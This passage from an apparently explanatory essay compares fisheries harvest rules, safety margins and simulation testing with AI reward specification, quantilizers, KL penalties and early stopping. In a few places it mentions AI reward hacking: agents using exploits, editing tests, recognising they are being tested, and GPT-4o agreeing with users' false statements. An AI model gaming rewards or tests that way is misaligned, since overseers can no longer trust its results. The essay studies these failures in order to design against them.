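This isn't necessarily bad for the person, who may gain more from the rewarded attributes than they lose. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. For every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or bad. If so, then for any u, however low, optimising any incomplete reward eventually brings utility down to u or below, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. If the condition doesn't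 hold, there is no such guarantee. Diminishing returns usually satisfy it, because each further gain in a rewarded attribute is worth less than the sacrifice it requires.

A fishery meets some of these conditions. Boats and predators compete for the same 96 kt of prey, and an agent rewarded for the long-run catch would reduce the predators as far as possible. But their population can't fall below zero, so the loss is limited unless people regard extinction as infinitely bad. If the value of the fishery is the square root of the catch plus the square root of what the predators eat, it is 9.8 with no fishing, 13.9 when each side gets 48 kt, and 10 when the fleet takes 100 kt and the predators are gone. Value rises over the first half of the fishing, which makes the later damage harder to foresee. Utility also rises before it falls in the paper's content-recommendation example.

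Food webs also differ from the model because their parts don't always compete. An agent rewarded for cod over a long period has a reason to protect capelin if it has learned that cod need them, but not to protect a seabird that eats capelin and does nothing for cod. Real managers also usually stop when they reach a target and revisit it later, while the theorem assumes that the agent fully optimises a fixed reward.

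A developer can't simply list everything that matters. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares rewards to legal contracts, which routinely leave things out because complete contracts are impossible or too costly to write. It recommends designing AI systems on the assumption that the reward will be incomplete.

### Penalising side effects

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an agent could hold every omitted attribute constant, any gain in its score would be a real gain, but they note how hard it is to protect a large and unknown set of attributes. They also prove that a person can keep gaining by repeatedly changing the reward to cover whatever currently matters most, provided the agent doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than the person can respond. A predator population that halves every 21 years leaves plenty of time to respond, but only if somebody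 is monitoring it.

Other researchers subtract a penalty for side effects from the reward. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed in 2017 to measure an agent's impact by comparing the likely state of the world with how it would likely be if the agent had never existed. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues instead penalise an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. Driving a species extinct would incur a large penalty under this measure, because no later action could bring it back.

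In a system that changes on its own, penalizing any departure from the starting state gives the agent a reason to prevent natural changes too, for example by culling a recovering predator. Comparing with an unfished sea avoids this, but someone must then estimate what that sea would look like, using the same uncertain food-web models.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tests a method that doesn't require a list of what to protect. The method penalises changes in the agent's ability to pursue a randomly generated goal. In worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules, the agent completed its task and avoided many side effects. The cells changed on their own, as fish stocks do, but the agent could see them, whereas a fishing agent could not see most of the sea.

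The size and shape of the penalty are also value judgments. Suppose an agent earns one point for each kilotonne of yearly catch and loses λ points multiplied by the share of predators it eliminates. In the long run, it will catch 100 kt a year and wipe out the predators if λ is below 100, and won't fish at all if λ is above 100. No value of λ produces a compromise, because each additional kilotonne eliminates the same number of predators. If the penalty instead grows with the square of the share lost, an agent with λ = 96 catches 48 kt a year and leaves half the predators.

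A floor like the one in Farcas and Rossberg's simulations requires a list of the species to protect and a reasonably good estimate of how many of each are left, but no one has to decide how large a catch would make up for losing a species.

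## From a target to a limit: safety margins and control rules

A minimum population size for a species is a limit, which managers try never to cross. Until the 1990s, fisheries law mostly gave them a target instead. A manager who aims for the peak of the yield curve, with errors equally likely in either direction, will fish too hard about half the time. The UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995, which covers stocks that straddle national waters or migrate across oceans, treated the peak as a limit.

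### Limits, targets and triggers

The agreement's second annex separates two kinds of reference point by how often managers may exceed them (FAO, 1995). A limit marks the edge of safe biological conditions, and the risk of crossing it must be "very low". A target expresses what managers want from the fishery, and they must not exceed it on average. A fleet can therefore fish somewhat above its target in many years and still comply, as long as it hardly ever crosses the limit.

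The annex makes FMSY "a minimum standard for limit reference points". Governments may choose a stricter limit but not a looser one. For the imaginary stock, 0.20 becomes a limit to stay below instead of a target. The annex still allows BMSY as a rebuilding target for overfished stocks.

A trigger is a stock size at which managers start a response they have already agreed on. The annex requires such "pre-agreed" action, including measures for a stock only approaching a reference point. Canada had no such trigger in 1989, when the government allowed a northern cod catch nearly twice what its own target implied.

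Governments that know little about a stock must borrow provisional reference points from similar stocks and monitor the fishery more closely. This nearly reversed the approach of the 1955 Rome conference, which, in Finley's account, had let fishing continue until scientists could show damage. Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN talks, traces the annex to a working group set up in 1994 and to technical papers from the FAO.

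Scientists who advise on Atlantic tuna, quoted in an FAO paper, saw a potential conflict between the annex and their own older convention, which implied that FMSY was the target. They decided to test the options by simulation, stock by stock, before choosing any limits.

### How wide the buffer has to be

The target must be far enough from the limit to allow for mistakes. According to another FAO paper, scientists know reference points only approximately, "often with a poorly-defined level of error". The agreement also gives no figure for "very low".

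Suppose it means a 5% chance in any year, and that the real fishing rate scatters around the intended one with a typical proportional error of σ. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the highest acceptable target is

F = 0.20 × e^(−1.645σ).

Managers can aim for 0.17 when σ = 0.1, but only 0.12 when σ = 0.3. Aiming for 0.16 carries about a 1% chance of crossing the limit when σ = 0.1 and a 23% chance when σ = 0.3.

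Real errors look closer to the larger figure. Edgar and colleagues found that when scientists reassessed a stock, the new estimate for a given year differed from the previous one by a factor of 1.40 on average. For Pacific cod in the Gulf of Alaska the factor was 1.49, far outside the individual models' reported uncertainty. Managers who base a buffer on a model's own error bars will probably make it too small. A target of 0.16 allows for a 25% overestimate of the stock, but in 17% of the older assessments, the estimate of a stock's size relative to its historical peak was more than 50% too high.

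### A sloping rule

Managers can put a target, a trigger and a limit into one formula. For the imaginary stock, let the fleet fish at F = 0.16 when there are more than 400 kt in the sea. Below that, the rate falls in a straight line and reaches zero at 200 kt:

F = 0.16 × (B − 200)/200, for B between 200 and 400 kt.

In a steady environment the stock settles at K(1 − F/r) = 1,000 × (1 − 0.16/0.4) = 600 kt and yields 96 kt a year, 4% below the maximum catch. The margin may still raise profits, since 600 kt was also the most profitable stock size in the earlier example with fishing costs.

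The slope matters after a run of bad years. When the stock is at 300 kt, the sloping rule gives F = 0.08 and a catch of 24 kt. The stock grows by 84 kt a year before fishing, so it gains 60 kt after the catch. A fixed catch of 100 kt would shrink it by 16 kt a year. With a constant rate of 0.20, the stock would take almost five years to recover to 400 kt, compared with just over two under the sloping rule.

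This reduces fishers' income in the years when they can least afford it. When the stock falls by a quarter, from 400 to 300 kt, the catch falls by more than 60%, from 64 to 24 kt. The slope also magnifies errors in the stock estimate. If scientists overestimate a stock of 300 kt by 10%, the permitted catch rises by 43%, from 24 to 34 kt.

This is a problem because the overestimates that Edgar and colleagues found were largest for depleted stocks and in the year when managers act. Suppose the imaginary stock is really at 200 kt, where the fishery should close, but the assessment puts it at 400 kt. The rule then permits a catch of 0.16 × 400 = 64 kt, which is exactly how much a 200 kt stock grows in a year. If the error persists, the stock stays at 200 kt while managers believe it is at 400 kt. Edgar and colleagues suspect that many intensively managed stocks could be "locked into an overfished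 state" in roughly this way. After correcting for past bias, they estimate that 53 of their 230 stocks are below 20% of their historical maximum, a common limit, compared with 41 in the current assessments.

### Pretty good yield

A margin of 4% is cheap because the yield curve is flat near its peak. If x is the stock as a share of K, the steady yield as a share of MSY is

4x(1 − x) = 1 − (2x − 1)².

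This is at least 0.8 when (2x − 1)² is at most 0.2, so x must lie between (1 − √0.2)/2 and (1 + √0.2)/2, or about 0.28 and 0.72. Any stock between 276 and 724 kt therefore gives at least 80 kt a year. Fisheries scientists call this "pretty good yield".

Both ends of the range yield 80 kt, but the fleet has to fish at a rate of 0.29 when the stock is 276 kt and only 0.11 when it is 724 kt. Fishing the larger stock takes much less effort and leaves far more fish in reserve.

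Keeping a real stock large may lose more yield than Schaefer's curve predicts. Hilborn (2010), in *Pretty Good Yield and exploited fishes*, found that stocks generally give at least 80% of MSY when they are at 20 to 50% of their unfished size. That range depends mainly on how strongly recruitment compensates for a shortage of adults, and hardly at all on natural mortality, growth or age at maturity. Pella and Tomlinson's yield curve with shape parameter m = 0.5, which peaks at a smaller stock size than Schaefer's, gives a range with a similar upper end, 8 to 52%.

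So the yield lost to a margin depends on the shape of the curve, which is hard to estimate. The target that Pauly and Froese recommend, 60% of the unfished stock, yields 96% of MSY on Schaefer's curve but only 70% when m = 0.5. A loss that large matters to a country that needs the food. Smaller margins risk less yield on either curve. MPI's *Operational Guidelines for Harvest Strategy Standard* (2011), from New Zealand's fisheries ministry, observes that giving up a little yield can keep a stock well above BMSY and make the fish cheaper to catch.

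### Did the stocks recover?

In *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (2020), Hilborn and colleagues compiled trends for stocks that scientists assess, which supply about half of the reported marine catch. On average, these stocks were growing and at their target levels. Regions with less developed management fished three times as hard and had half the abundance.

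The timing of the recovery also points to management as a cause. According to Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Fish populations around the world are improving* (2020), a summary from Hilborn's own university, fishing pressure on the assessed stocks rose until the mid-1990s and then fell, and abundance recovered. The United States began requiring rebuilding plans and catch limits in 1996, and the EU reformed its policy in 2002. The summary also reports that 78% of the stocks that a 2009 study classed as overfished have since improved. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because in any group of stocks chosen for being in bad shape, some will improve by chance.

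*Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain* (Britten, Duarte and Worm, 2021) reanalysed the same database. It calculated the global average in ten ways, using different weightings and two definitions of the biomass target, and in four of them stocks had not recovered. Up to 48% of individual stocks were still below their biomass targets, and the average trend in biomass was barely above zero. Fishing pressure had improved more clearly, with the share of stocks fished above the sustainable rate falling from a peak of 59% in 1989 to at most 40% by 2016. Managers control fishing pressure, so this finding supports the reforms even if the fish have been slow to respond.

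The FAO's figures cover many more stocks, including poorly managed ones. In the FAO's 2026 review, 62.4% of stocks were within sustainable levels, down from 64.5% in the previous report, according to the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies seafood (MSC, 2026). Down To Earth's *India world's number two fish producer, tops inland catches* (2026) dates these figures to 2023 and 2021, respectively.

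This fall is weak evidence of a real decline, because the FAO has changed its method. It used to follow about 500 stocks and now follows 2,665, mostly because it has split up stocks that it used to assess together (Mongabay, 2026). European hake in the Mediterranean, for example, now counts as 12 stocks instead of one. One edition of the UN Statistics Division's *Life below water* put the sustainable share for 2021 at 62.3%, and a later edition, using the expanded assessments, put it at 64.5%. The new method therefore moved the 2021 figure by as much as the reported fall.

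The decline is larger when stocks are weighted by catch. About 72.6% of landings in 2023 came from sustainable stocks, compared with the 77.2% that World Fishing reported from the FAO's previous review. The FAO's revisions may explain part of this decline too, though the switch in method had barely changed the 2021 figure, which was 76.9% before the switch.

The differences between regions are too large to be explained by how stocks are counted. In 2023, the share of stocks fished sustainably was 89.3% in the Northeast Pacific, 47.1% in the Eastern Central Atlantic and 45.7% in the Mediterranean and Black Sea. Just over 91% of assessed tuna stocks were fished sustainably, which *Five takeaways from the FAO's SOFIA Report 2026* (Wyke, 2026) links to precautionary management by the tuna commissions.

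Management is probably a large part of the reason, but well-managed regions also tend to be richer, and valuable stocks attract money for surveys. Manuel Barange, who heads the FAO's fisheries division, told Mongabay that managing low-value stocks such as West African sardinella in the same way would be "financially crippling". The comparisons support surveys, catch limits and enforcement as a package, but they can't isolate what limits or sloping rules contributed.

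### Holding back an AI optimiser

In reinforcement learning, a higher score is normally better no matter how high it already is, so the reward specification sets no limit. AI researchers have proposed several ways to add a safety margin.

One is the quantilizer, which the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. It needs a base distribution, meaning a model of how people whom the developer trusts would act. It ranks those actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so for any harm h that is never negative,

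E[h | quantilizer] ≤ E[h | base]/q.

Suppose trusted managers would set a quota that ruins the stock one time in a thousand. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would set such a quota at most one time in a hundred. An agent that maximises the proxy might set one every time, if the proxy rates it highest. The main advantage of the quantilizer's bound is that it holds whatever is wrong with the proxy.

But a quantilizer is only as good as its base distribution, and the quotas that Canada set for northern cod in the 1980s would make a poor one. The risk also accumulates. If the chance of a ruinous quota is 1% a year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is 39%, compared with 5% for the trusted managers. And a quantilizer will rarely find a good action that those managers would almost never have tried.

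Developers of language models more often subtract a penalty for departing from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Training then maximises

E[r(a)] − α × D(π, π₀), where D(π, π₀) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a)).

Here π₀ is the reference policy, π is the new one, α sets the strength of the penalty, and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The best policy under this objective gives each action a probability proportional to π₀(a) × e^(r(a)/α).

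Unlike the quantilizer's 1/q, the factor e^(r(a)/α) has no upper bound. If α = 1 and the reference policy would use an exploit once in a million attempts, the trained agent uses it about 2% of the time when the exploit scores 10 points more than everything else, and 99.8% of the time when it scores 20 points more. The penalty therefore protects the goal only if the proxy never overrates a bad action by very much.

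It also assumes that the exploit is rare under the reference policy. That may not hold for a model that has already learned about the test environment, like some of those in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*.

Another approach is to stop training early. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied when that helps. They built small simulated worlds, such as grids with a cliff along one edge, and paired a true reward with proxies of varying similarity to it. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure, and in 19.3% of the experiments the true reward ended below its peak.

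In one of the two setups, "pressure" meant shrinking a bonus for acting at random. That bonus is mathematically the same as a penalty for departing from a reference policy that picks every action equally often, so the result also describes what happens as a developer weakens such a penalty. In most cases weakening it did no harm, but in a substantial minority, weakening it past a certain point led to worse results on the goal.

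The explanation is geometric. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. This makes each policy a point in a many-sided solid and each reward a direction in that space. Training moves the policy straight in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face of the solid, where some action's probability has fallen to zero and can't go lower. The policy then moves along that face. If the goal's direction is less than 90° from the proxy's, the first stretch always improves performance on the goal, but the movement along the face may not.

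Suppose the developer knows that the directions of the proxy and the goal differ by at most an angle θ, and let φ be the angle between the current step and the proxy. The angle between the step and the goal could then be as large as φ + θ. Once that sum exceeds 90°, which happens when cos φ < sin θ, the step may reduce progress on the goal. Cos φ is the proxy reward gained per unit of change in behaviour, as a fraction of the maximum possible. The developer should therefore stop when this fraction drops below sin θ, which is 0.5 for θ = 30°.

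Canada's F0.1 target for cod had nearly the same form, with a threshold of a tenth of the initial slope. If sin θ is 0.1, θ is about 6°. But the tenth was a convention, while θ is supposed to measure how wrong the proxy could be.

In the experiments, stopping this way prevented the drop every time. But it also lost some true reward, because the rule stops as soon as continuing might reduce the reward under any goal within θ. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports average losses of 10 to 44%, depending on the environment. If the real angle is larger than θ, the result can be as bad as with no stopping at all.

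The angle θ is hard to estimate. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using expert judgments of the true reward, but θ depends on all situations, including those that never came up in testing. For example, if a developer compared a reward for a fixed catch with a reward for a fixed rate only when the stock was at BMSY, they would estimate that θ was near zero.

Not every form of restraint carries over to fishing. Karwowski and colleagues found that the drop was less severe in short-sighted agents, which discount future rewards heavily. But heavier discounting gives an agent that manages a fish stock more reason to deplete it.

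Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, are more pessimistic. They argue that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimising a proxy becomes harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that whether this point exists depends on the tails of the proxy's error, and a developer who can't write down the goal can't check those tails. Maier, Maier and David conclude that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation, imposed either by stopping training early or by restricting what the model can represent. They also think the harmful case is a plausible default, although the proofs they draw on cover only particular families of distributions. Their argument is a good reason to want a margin, but it gives a developer no way to choose the margin's size or to show that a given limit stops optimisation before it becomes harmful.

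### Do margins only delay failure?

A margin changes how hard a fleet or an agent pursues the proxy but not the proxy itself, so a sceptic could reasonably expect the same failure a few years later. To check this, the table shows the imaginary stock under three rules: a fixed rate equal to FMSY, a lower fixed rate, and the sloping rule. In each row after the first, something is wrong that managers don't know about.

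| What is wrong | Fixed rate, 0.20 | Fixed rate, 0.16 | Sloping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 kt, yields 100 kt a year | 600 kt, yields 96 kt | 600 kt, yields 96 kt |
| Estimate is always double the stock | Stock dies out | 200 kt, yields 64 kt | 200 kt, yields 64 kt |
| Hyperstable index, β = 0.3 | Collapses from below 327 kt | Collapses from below 179 kt | Recovers from any size |
| Hyperstable index, β = 0.1 | Collapses from below about 450 kt | Collapses from below about 250 kt | Collapses from below about 250 kt |
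| Natural mortality rises by 0.2 a year | Stock dies out | 100 kt, yields 16 kt | 300 kt, yields 24 kt |
| A predator needs 600 kt of this fish | Predator dies out | Predator dies out, more slowly | Predator dies out, more slowly |

(Both hyperstable indices are accurate at 500 kt.)

The sceptic is wrong about several of these errors. When natural mortality rises, the managers' model is badly out of date, and the stock can now yield at most 25 kt a year. The sloping rule still takes 24 kt and leaves a healthy stock, without any revision. This works because the error shows up as a smaller stock, and the rule sets the fishing rate according to stock size. The lower fixed rate also saves the stock, but at a third of the size.

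With β = 0.1, the index barely falls as the fish disappear, so the slope doesn't take effect until the stock is almost gone. The sloping rule therefore does no better than the lower fixed rate.

The sceptic is right about the predator. At 600 kt the fished stock looks fine, but the fleet takes all 96 kt of the stock's yearly growth and leaves none for the predator. Managers who looked only at the fished stock would have no reason to fish less.

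The AI methods resemble the lower fixed rate more than the slope. A developer usually sets q, α or θ in advance, and none of them tightens automatically when progress towards the goal starts to worsen. A closer match to the sloping rule would reduce optimisation as results worsen on a test that the reward doesn't include, but it too would miss anything the test doesn't measure.

Delay can still be useful if people spend the time learning what they left out. Karwowski and colleagues propose using their stopping rule this way. The developer would pause training when the proxy's uncertainty starts to matter, gather more information about the true reward, and resume training with a better proxy and a smaller θ.

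## Testing a rule in simulation before using it

Some of the rules for the imaginary stock failed with only one error at a time and no good or bad years. In real fisheries, errors occur together, and random variation adds to their effects. Management strategy evaluation tests a rule against many such errors at once by simulating the whole management cycle over decades.

### How the simulation works

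Managers first turn their aims into quantities a computer can calculate. *Management strategy evaluation*, a guide to good practice by Punt, Butterworth and colleagues (2014), gives the example of avoiding overfishing. That aim could become a yearly chance of at most 5% that the stock drops below 20% of its unfished size. Other common measures are the average catch and how much it varies between years.

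Scientists then build several "operating models", which are rival accounts of the true system. One might have r = 0.4, another r = 0.2, and a third might have two populations that rarely mix. Each model also includes survey errors and the fleet's tendency to exceed its quota. The scientists fit the models to past data where they can, and keep some less likely ones as stress tests.

Suppose the true stock in one model is 350 kt, but the simulated survey estimates it at 300 kt. The sloping rule uses only the survey figure, so it sets F at 0.08 and the quota at 24 kt. The true stock grows by 91 kt and ends the year at 417 kt. The next survey is too high, at 460 kt. The rule now sets the quota at 74 kt, and the stock ends the second year at 441 kt. The program simulates decades in this way, starts again with new random errors, and repeats all this for every combination of rule and model.

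A simpler method is to project the stock forward under a fixed quota. Punt and colleagues point out that this overstates the risk, because real managers would react to new data.

Usually no rule is best on every measure. A steadier catch, for example, has to be lower on average, because managers can't cut it quickly when the stock is small. Managers can discard the rules that fail a minimum standard, then weigh the trade-offs among the rest. According to Punt and colleagues, attempts to combine the measures into a single score have mostly failed, because decision-makers wanted to see how each rule performed on each objective.

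### Two procedures for whaling

South African scientists were the first to choose a quota rule by testing it in simulation, for anchovy in the 1980s. The most thorough early trials were for whales. In 1975 the International Whaling Commission (IWC), through which governments regulate whaling, adopted a procedure based on maximum sustainable yield (Gambell 1993, *International Management of Whales and Whaling*). To apply it, the IWC's scientists had to estimate each stock's current size, past size and productivity, but they could not do this well enough to agree.

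In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC) voted to pause commercial whaling from the 1986 season. IWC's *The 'moratorium'* lists scientific uncertainty among the reasons, along with disagreement over whether whaling was acceptable at all. The Commission's scientists then spent more than eight years developing a replacement, the Revised Management Procedure.

In *Assessing the Precautionary Nature of Fishery Management Strategies*, Kirkwood and Smith describe how the rule was chosen. The Commission had three objectives: stable catch limits, a low risk of depleting a stock below 54% of its carrying capacity, and the highest continuing yield. Keeping the risk of depletion low took priority. The 54% came from the old procedure, and Kirkwood and Smith call it essentially arbitrary. Any stock that scientists assessed as below this level would have a catch limit of zero.

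The procedure that won needs only two kinds of data, the history of catches and estimates of abundance with their margins of error. A simple population model uses these to estimate the number of whales N, their share of carrying capacity D, and a productivity parameter μ. When D is above 0.54, the catch limit is

3μ(D − 0.54)N.

With a carrying capacity of 10,000 and μ = 0.03, a stock of 7,400 whales has a limit of 133 a year, a stock of 6,400 has a limit of 58, and a stock of 5,400 has a limit of zero. This is another sloping rule, but it also allows for uncertainty. The algorithm calculates a range of plausible limits and uses one below the middle, so poorer data lead to a lower limit. It also treats the margins of error as four times as wide as reported, so a single survey that overestimates the population by chance can't raise the limit much.

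The tuning sets how far below the middle the algorithm picks. *Simulation trials for a re-tuned Catch Limit Algorithm* (Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder, 2006) gives three settings, which leave a typical simulated stock at 60%, 66% or 72% of carrying capacity after 100 years when the maximum sustainable yield is only 1% of the mature whales.

Five candidate procedures went through the trials. Each trial covered 100 years of whaling, and the scientists ran it at least 100 times. In the mild trials, the whales followed conventional models and the abundance estimates were unbiased. The harder ones included:

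- surveys that were too high or too low, with the bias sometimes changing over time
- inaccurate records of past catches
- cycles or steady declines in carrying capacity and productivity
- occasional epidemics
- whales whose numbers responded to crowding in ways the procedures did not assume.

Most of the five candidate procedures did well in the mild trials, but their results differed much more in the harder trials. All five passed, and the scientist Justin Cooke developed the best one. Kirkwood and Smith report that making a procedure's own population model more realistic did not necessarily improve its performance. The way catch limits responded automatically to poor data mattered more.

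The Commission accepted the new procedure but kept the moratorium, so it has never used the procedure to set commercial catches. Norway has used the algorithm for its minke whaling, and Japan's RMP Team calculated limits with it when Japan left the Commission in 2019. The Commission did use a tested rule for the bowhead whales that native communities hunt off Alaska and Russia. Several teams competed to design the rule, and the final version, adopted in 2003, averaged the two best entries.

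### Quotas for southern bluefin tuna

The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) turned to simulation after its members had failed for almost a decade to agree on a quota. *Developing a management procedure robust to uncertainty for southern bluefin tuna* (Kurota, Hiramatsu and colleagues, 2010) attributes the deadlock to uncertain stock assessments. Members also disagreed about how to turn scientific advice into a quota. In 2011 they adopted a tested rule, the Bali Procedure, and in 2019 they replaced it with the Cape Town Procedure.

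The new rule adjusts the existing quota using three measurements, which CCSBT describes in its specification. The first is the catch rate of Japanese longline boats. The second comes from the DNA of adults and juveniles, which scientists use to count parent-offspring and half-sibling pairs in their samples and so estimate the number of adults. The third is an estimate of the number of two-year-olds from gene tagging. In 2017 scientists took tissue from 6,480 young fish and released them. A year later they compared it with tissue from 11,932 fish in the catch and found 67 matches, which implies a total of about 1.15 million two-year-olds (6,480 × 11,932 / 67).

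If the recent average is between 1 and 2.6 million two-year-olds, this measurement does not change the quota. Outside that range, a low average changes the quota more than a high one does. An average 20% below the range multiplies the quota by 0.8^1.5, a cut of 28%, while an average 20% above it multiplies the quota by 1.2^0.25, a rise of less than 5%.

The quota can't change by more than 3,000 tonnes at a time. From a quota of 18,000 tonnes, a 28% cut would be about 5,000 tonnes, but the cap would limit it to 3,000. Kirkwood and Smith warn that such caps can stop managers from reacting in time to a falling stock. The Commission included the cap when it tested the whole procedure in simulation, so the results took this danger into account.

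Catch rates could be as misleading for tuna as they were for northern cod, but the two genetic measurements don't depend in the same way on how easily boats find fish. CCSBT also carries out a full stock assessment every three years. Because it doesn't use the assessment to set the quota, the assessment can serve as a check on the rule.

### Exceptional circumstances

Simulation testing supports using a rule only in conditions like those simulated. CSIRO (2020), Australia's national science agency, defines exceptional circumstances for this fishery as events or observations outside the range for which the Commission tested its procedure.

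Under CCSBT's *Metarules for the Cape Town Procedure*, the scientific committee checks every year for exceptional circumstances. One possible sign is a catch rate or a count of young fish outside the range that contained 95% of the simulated values. Missing data, catches above the quota, and new knowledge that would appreciably change the operating models are also possible signs.

Finding such a sign does not automatically suspend the rule. The committee must first judge how severe the problem is, and it might then only ask for more data or a review of the procedure. If the danger is that the quota is too high, the rule's figure can become an upper limit, and an urgent assessment determines how far below it the quota should be. The members then decide. The clause is not for small adjustments, because these would bring back the old haggling over quotas.

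In 2012 an aerial survey of young tuna gave a very low result, at the edge of the simulated range. The committee left the quota alone because the Bali Procedure had worked in trials with poor recruitment. It identified exceptional circumstances in other years too, both good and bad for the stock, but never recommended overriding that procedure's quota.

Some false alarms are inevitable. If the models are right and two independent measurements each have a 5% chance of falling outside their range in a given year, at least one will do so about every ten years. It therefore makes sense to judge separately how serious each alarm is. But the people deciding would already know the consequences of suspending the rule, and the record doesn't show whether they would suspend it when they should.

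### What the trials can miss

The true system may not match any of the operating models. Kirkwood and Smith acknowledge that scientists can almost always imagine a reality in which a given strategy would fail, so scientists have to judge how credible that reality is. One method they describe gives the most weight to hypotheses supported by data from the same stock, followed by those supported by data from similar species, then from any species, and the least to those that rest on theory alone. This keeps far-fetched objections from blocking every rule, but it also gives the least weight to dangers that nobody has recorded anywhere.

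Martien, Gregovich and Punt note in *Defining the appropriate 'Unit-To-Conserve' under the International Whaling Commission's Revised Management Procedure* that most of the original whale trials simulated either one population or two that exchanged no animals. None of the trials tested how the algorithm performs at different rates of movement between populations.

From 1998, the US fleet's quota for Pacific sardine was a share of the biomass above 150,000 tonnes. The share varied between 5 and 15% with the water temperature at a pier in La Jolla, California. Managers had chosen this rule by simulation, using a model in which the environment affected the stock's productivity. By 2013, scientists had found that temperatures at the pier no longer followed the same trends as most measurements offshore. Managers revised the rule in 2014, using new simulations.

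Punt and colleagues recommend testing a range of possibilities wide enough that later discoveries will narrow it rather than widen it. They admit that scientists can seldom include every important uncertainty.

The performance measures are also open to bargaining. A "2% risk" of falling below a limit could mean a 2% chance each year or a 2% chance over a whole 20-year simulation. If the years are independent, a 2% yearly chance becomes 33% over 20 years. A fishing company and a conservation group could therefore agree on the number while wanting very different rules. The tuning of the whaling algorithm is negotiable too. Japan's scientists used 60%, the lowest of the three settings that Aldrin and colleagues list.

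Some bargaining is legitimate, because simulation can't determine how many whales people should want. But a group may wait to see which rule gives it the most fish and then argue for the measure on which that rule does best. Punt and colleagues accept that managers may change how they weight their objectives as results come in. That helps managers learn what is possible, but it also gives a group the chance to argue this way.

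Even with good models and measures, simulation testing can compare only the rules that somebody has proposed. Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design in complex fishery settings*. They instead had a computer search for good rules, which requires giving it a reward to maximize.

### Testing a reward specification

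A reward specification affects quotas indirectly, by determining which policy an optimiser chooses. A developer can therefore test it by running the optimiser in many simulated worlds and measuring how well the chosen policies achieve the goal. The table shows the results for three rewards applied to the imaginary fish stock, assuming that the optimiser has perfect information about each world and that fishing costs nothing.

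| Reward | World the developer expects (r = 0.4) | Slower-growing stock (r = 0.1) | Predator that needs 600 kt of this fish (r = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch, discounted at 10% a year | Holds 375 kt, catches 94 kt a year | Catches every fish | Predator dies out |
| Long-run average catch | Holds 500 kt, catches 100 kt | Holds 500 kt, catches 25 kt | Predator dies out |
| The same, but with no credit for any year in which the stock falls below 600 kt | Holds 600 kt, catches 96 kt | Holds 600 kt, catches 24 kt | Predator all but dies out |

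The discounted reward looks only slightly worse than the others when the simulated fish stock grows at the expected rate. When the stock grows more slowly, maximizing the discounted reward wipes it out, because the discount rate is as high as the stock's intrinsic growth rate, r.

The agent can score well on the third reward without protecting the predator. It can hold the prey at 300 kt for 46 years, which starves 99% of the predators and earns no credit, then let the prey recover to 600 kt and catch about 95 kt a year from then on. Because the reward is a long-run average, the 46 years without credit don't lower it. A developer who looked only at the score would see a success. A reward that stopped for good once fewer than half the predators remained would lead to a steady catch of 48 kt, but using it would require counting the predators.

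Montealegre-Mora and colleagues carried out part of such a test in a simulated fishery for walleye, a freshwater fish, in Alberta. They optimised harvest rules separately for three rewards: total catch, a steadier catch, and a catch of large trophy fish only. Which data were useful depended on the reward, as knowing the average weight of the fish improved the rules for trophy fishing but not for the other two. The simulations included rare, very large generations of young fish, but they used a single model of how the population works. The results therefore show how the choice of reward matters under that model, but not whether any of the three would be safe under a different one.

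For a coding agent, the simulated worlds could be programming tasks that differ in whether the agent can edit the tests, how many defects the tests miss, and what the users need. The developer would train an agent with the same reward in each world and then have people check the finished programs. This costs far more than simulating a fish stock, and the agent may recognise that it is being tested. Cooke's *Improvement of fishery-management advice through simulation testing of harvest algorithms* describes repeated testing and development as the way to find a robust rule. A developer who does the same with a reward risks fitting it to the worlds used for testing, and so should keep some worlds back for a final test.

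The developer can also write an exceptional-circumstances clause before training starts. It would list measures that are not part of the reward, the range each one takes across the simulated worlds, and what to do if one leaves its range. For GPT-4o, the list could have included how often the model agreed with users' false statements, and OpenAI's expert testers would have had a stated threshold to cite. The ranges must be wide enough to keep false alarms rare. With 20 independent measures and 95% ranges, 64% of checks would raise an alarm when nothing was wrong. Ranges of 99.7% would reduce that to about 6%.

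The clause should also name a replacement for the reward or model it suspends. When the tuna quota may be too high, the committee can treat the rule's figure as a ceiling while it works out a lower one. An AI developer could choose in advance which earlier version of the model to use until the investigation ends.

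## AI agents set to harvest simulated stocks

An optimiser with perfect information chooses the actions that earn the most reward. Real AI agents have to learn which actions score well, or infer them from written instructions, and they can get this wrong. Researchers have tested both kinds of agent on simulated stocks, and many of the stocks collapsed.

A stock can collapse even when the reward is right. To check the reward, a developer can use it to score both the collapse and the outcome people wanted. If the collapse scores higher, the reward is at fault. If it scores lower and one agent controlled all the fishing, the agent learned or reasoned poorly. If it scores lower and several agents shared the stock, they may have failed to coordinate, with each gaining by fishing harder even though they all ended up with less.

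### What reinforcement learning adds to a harvest rule

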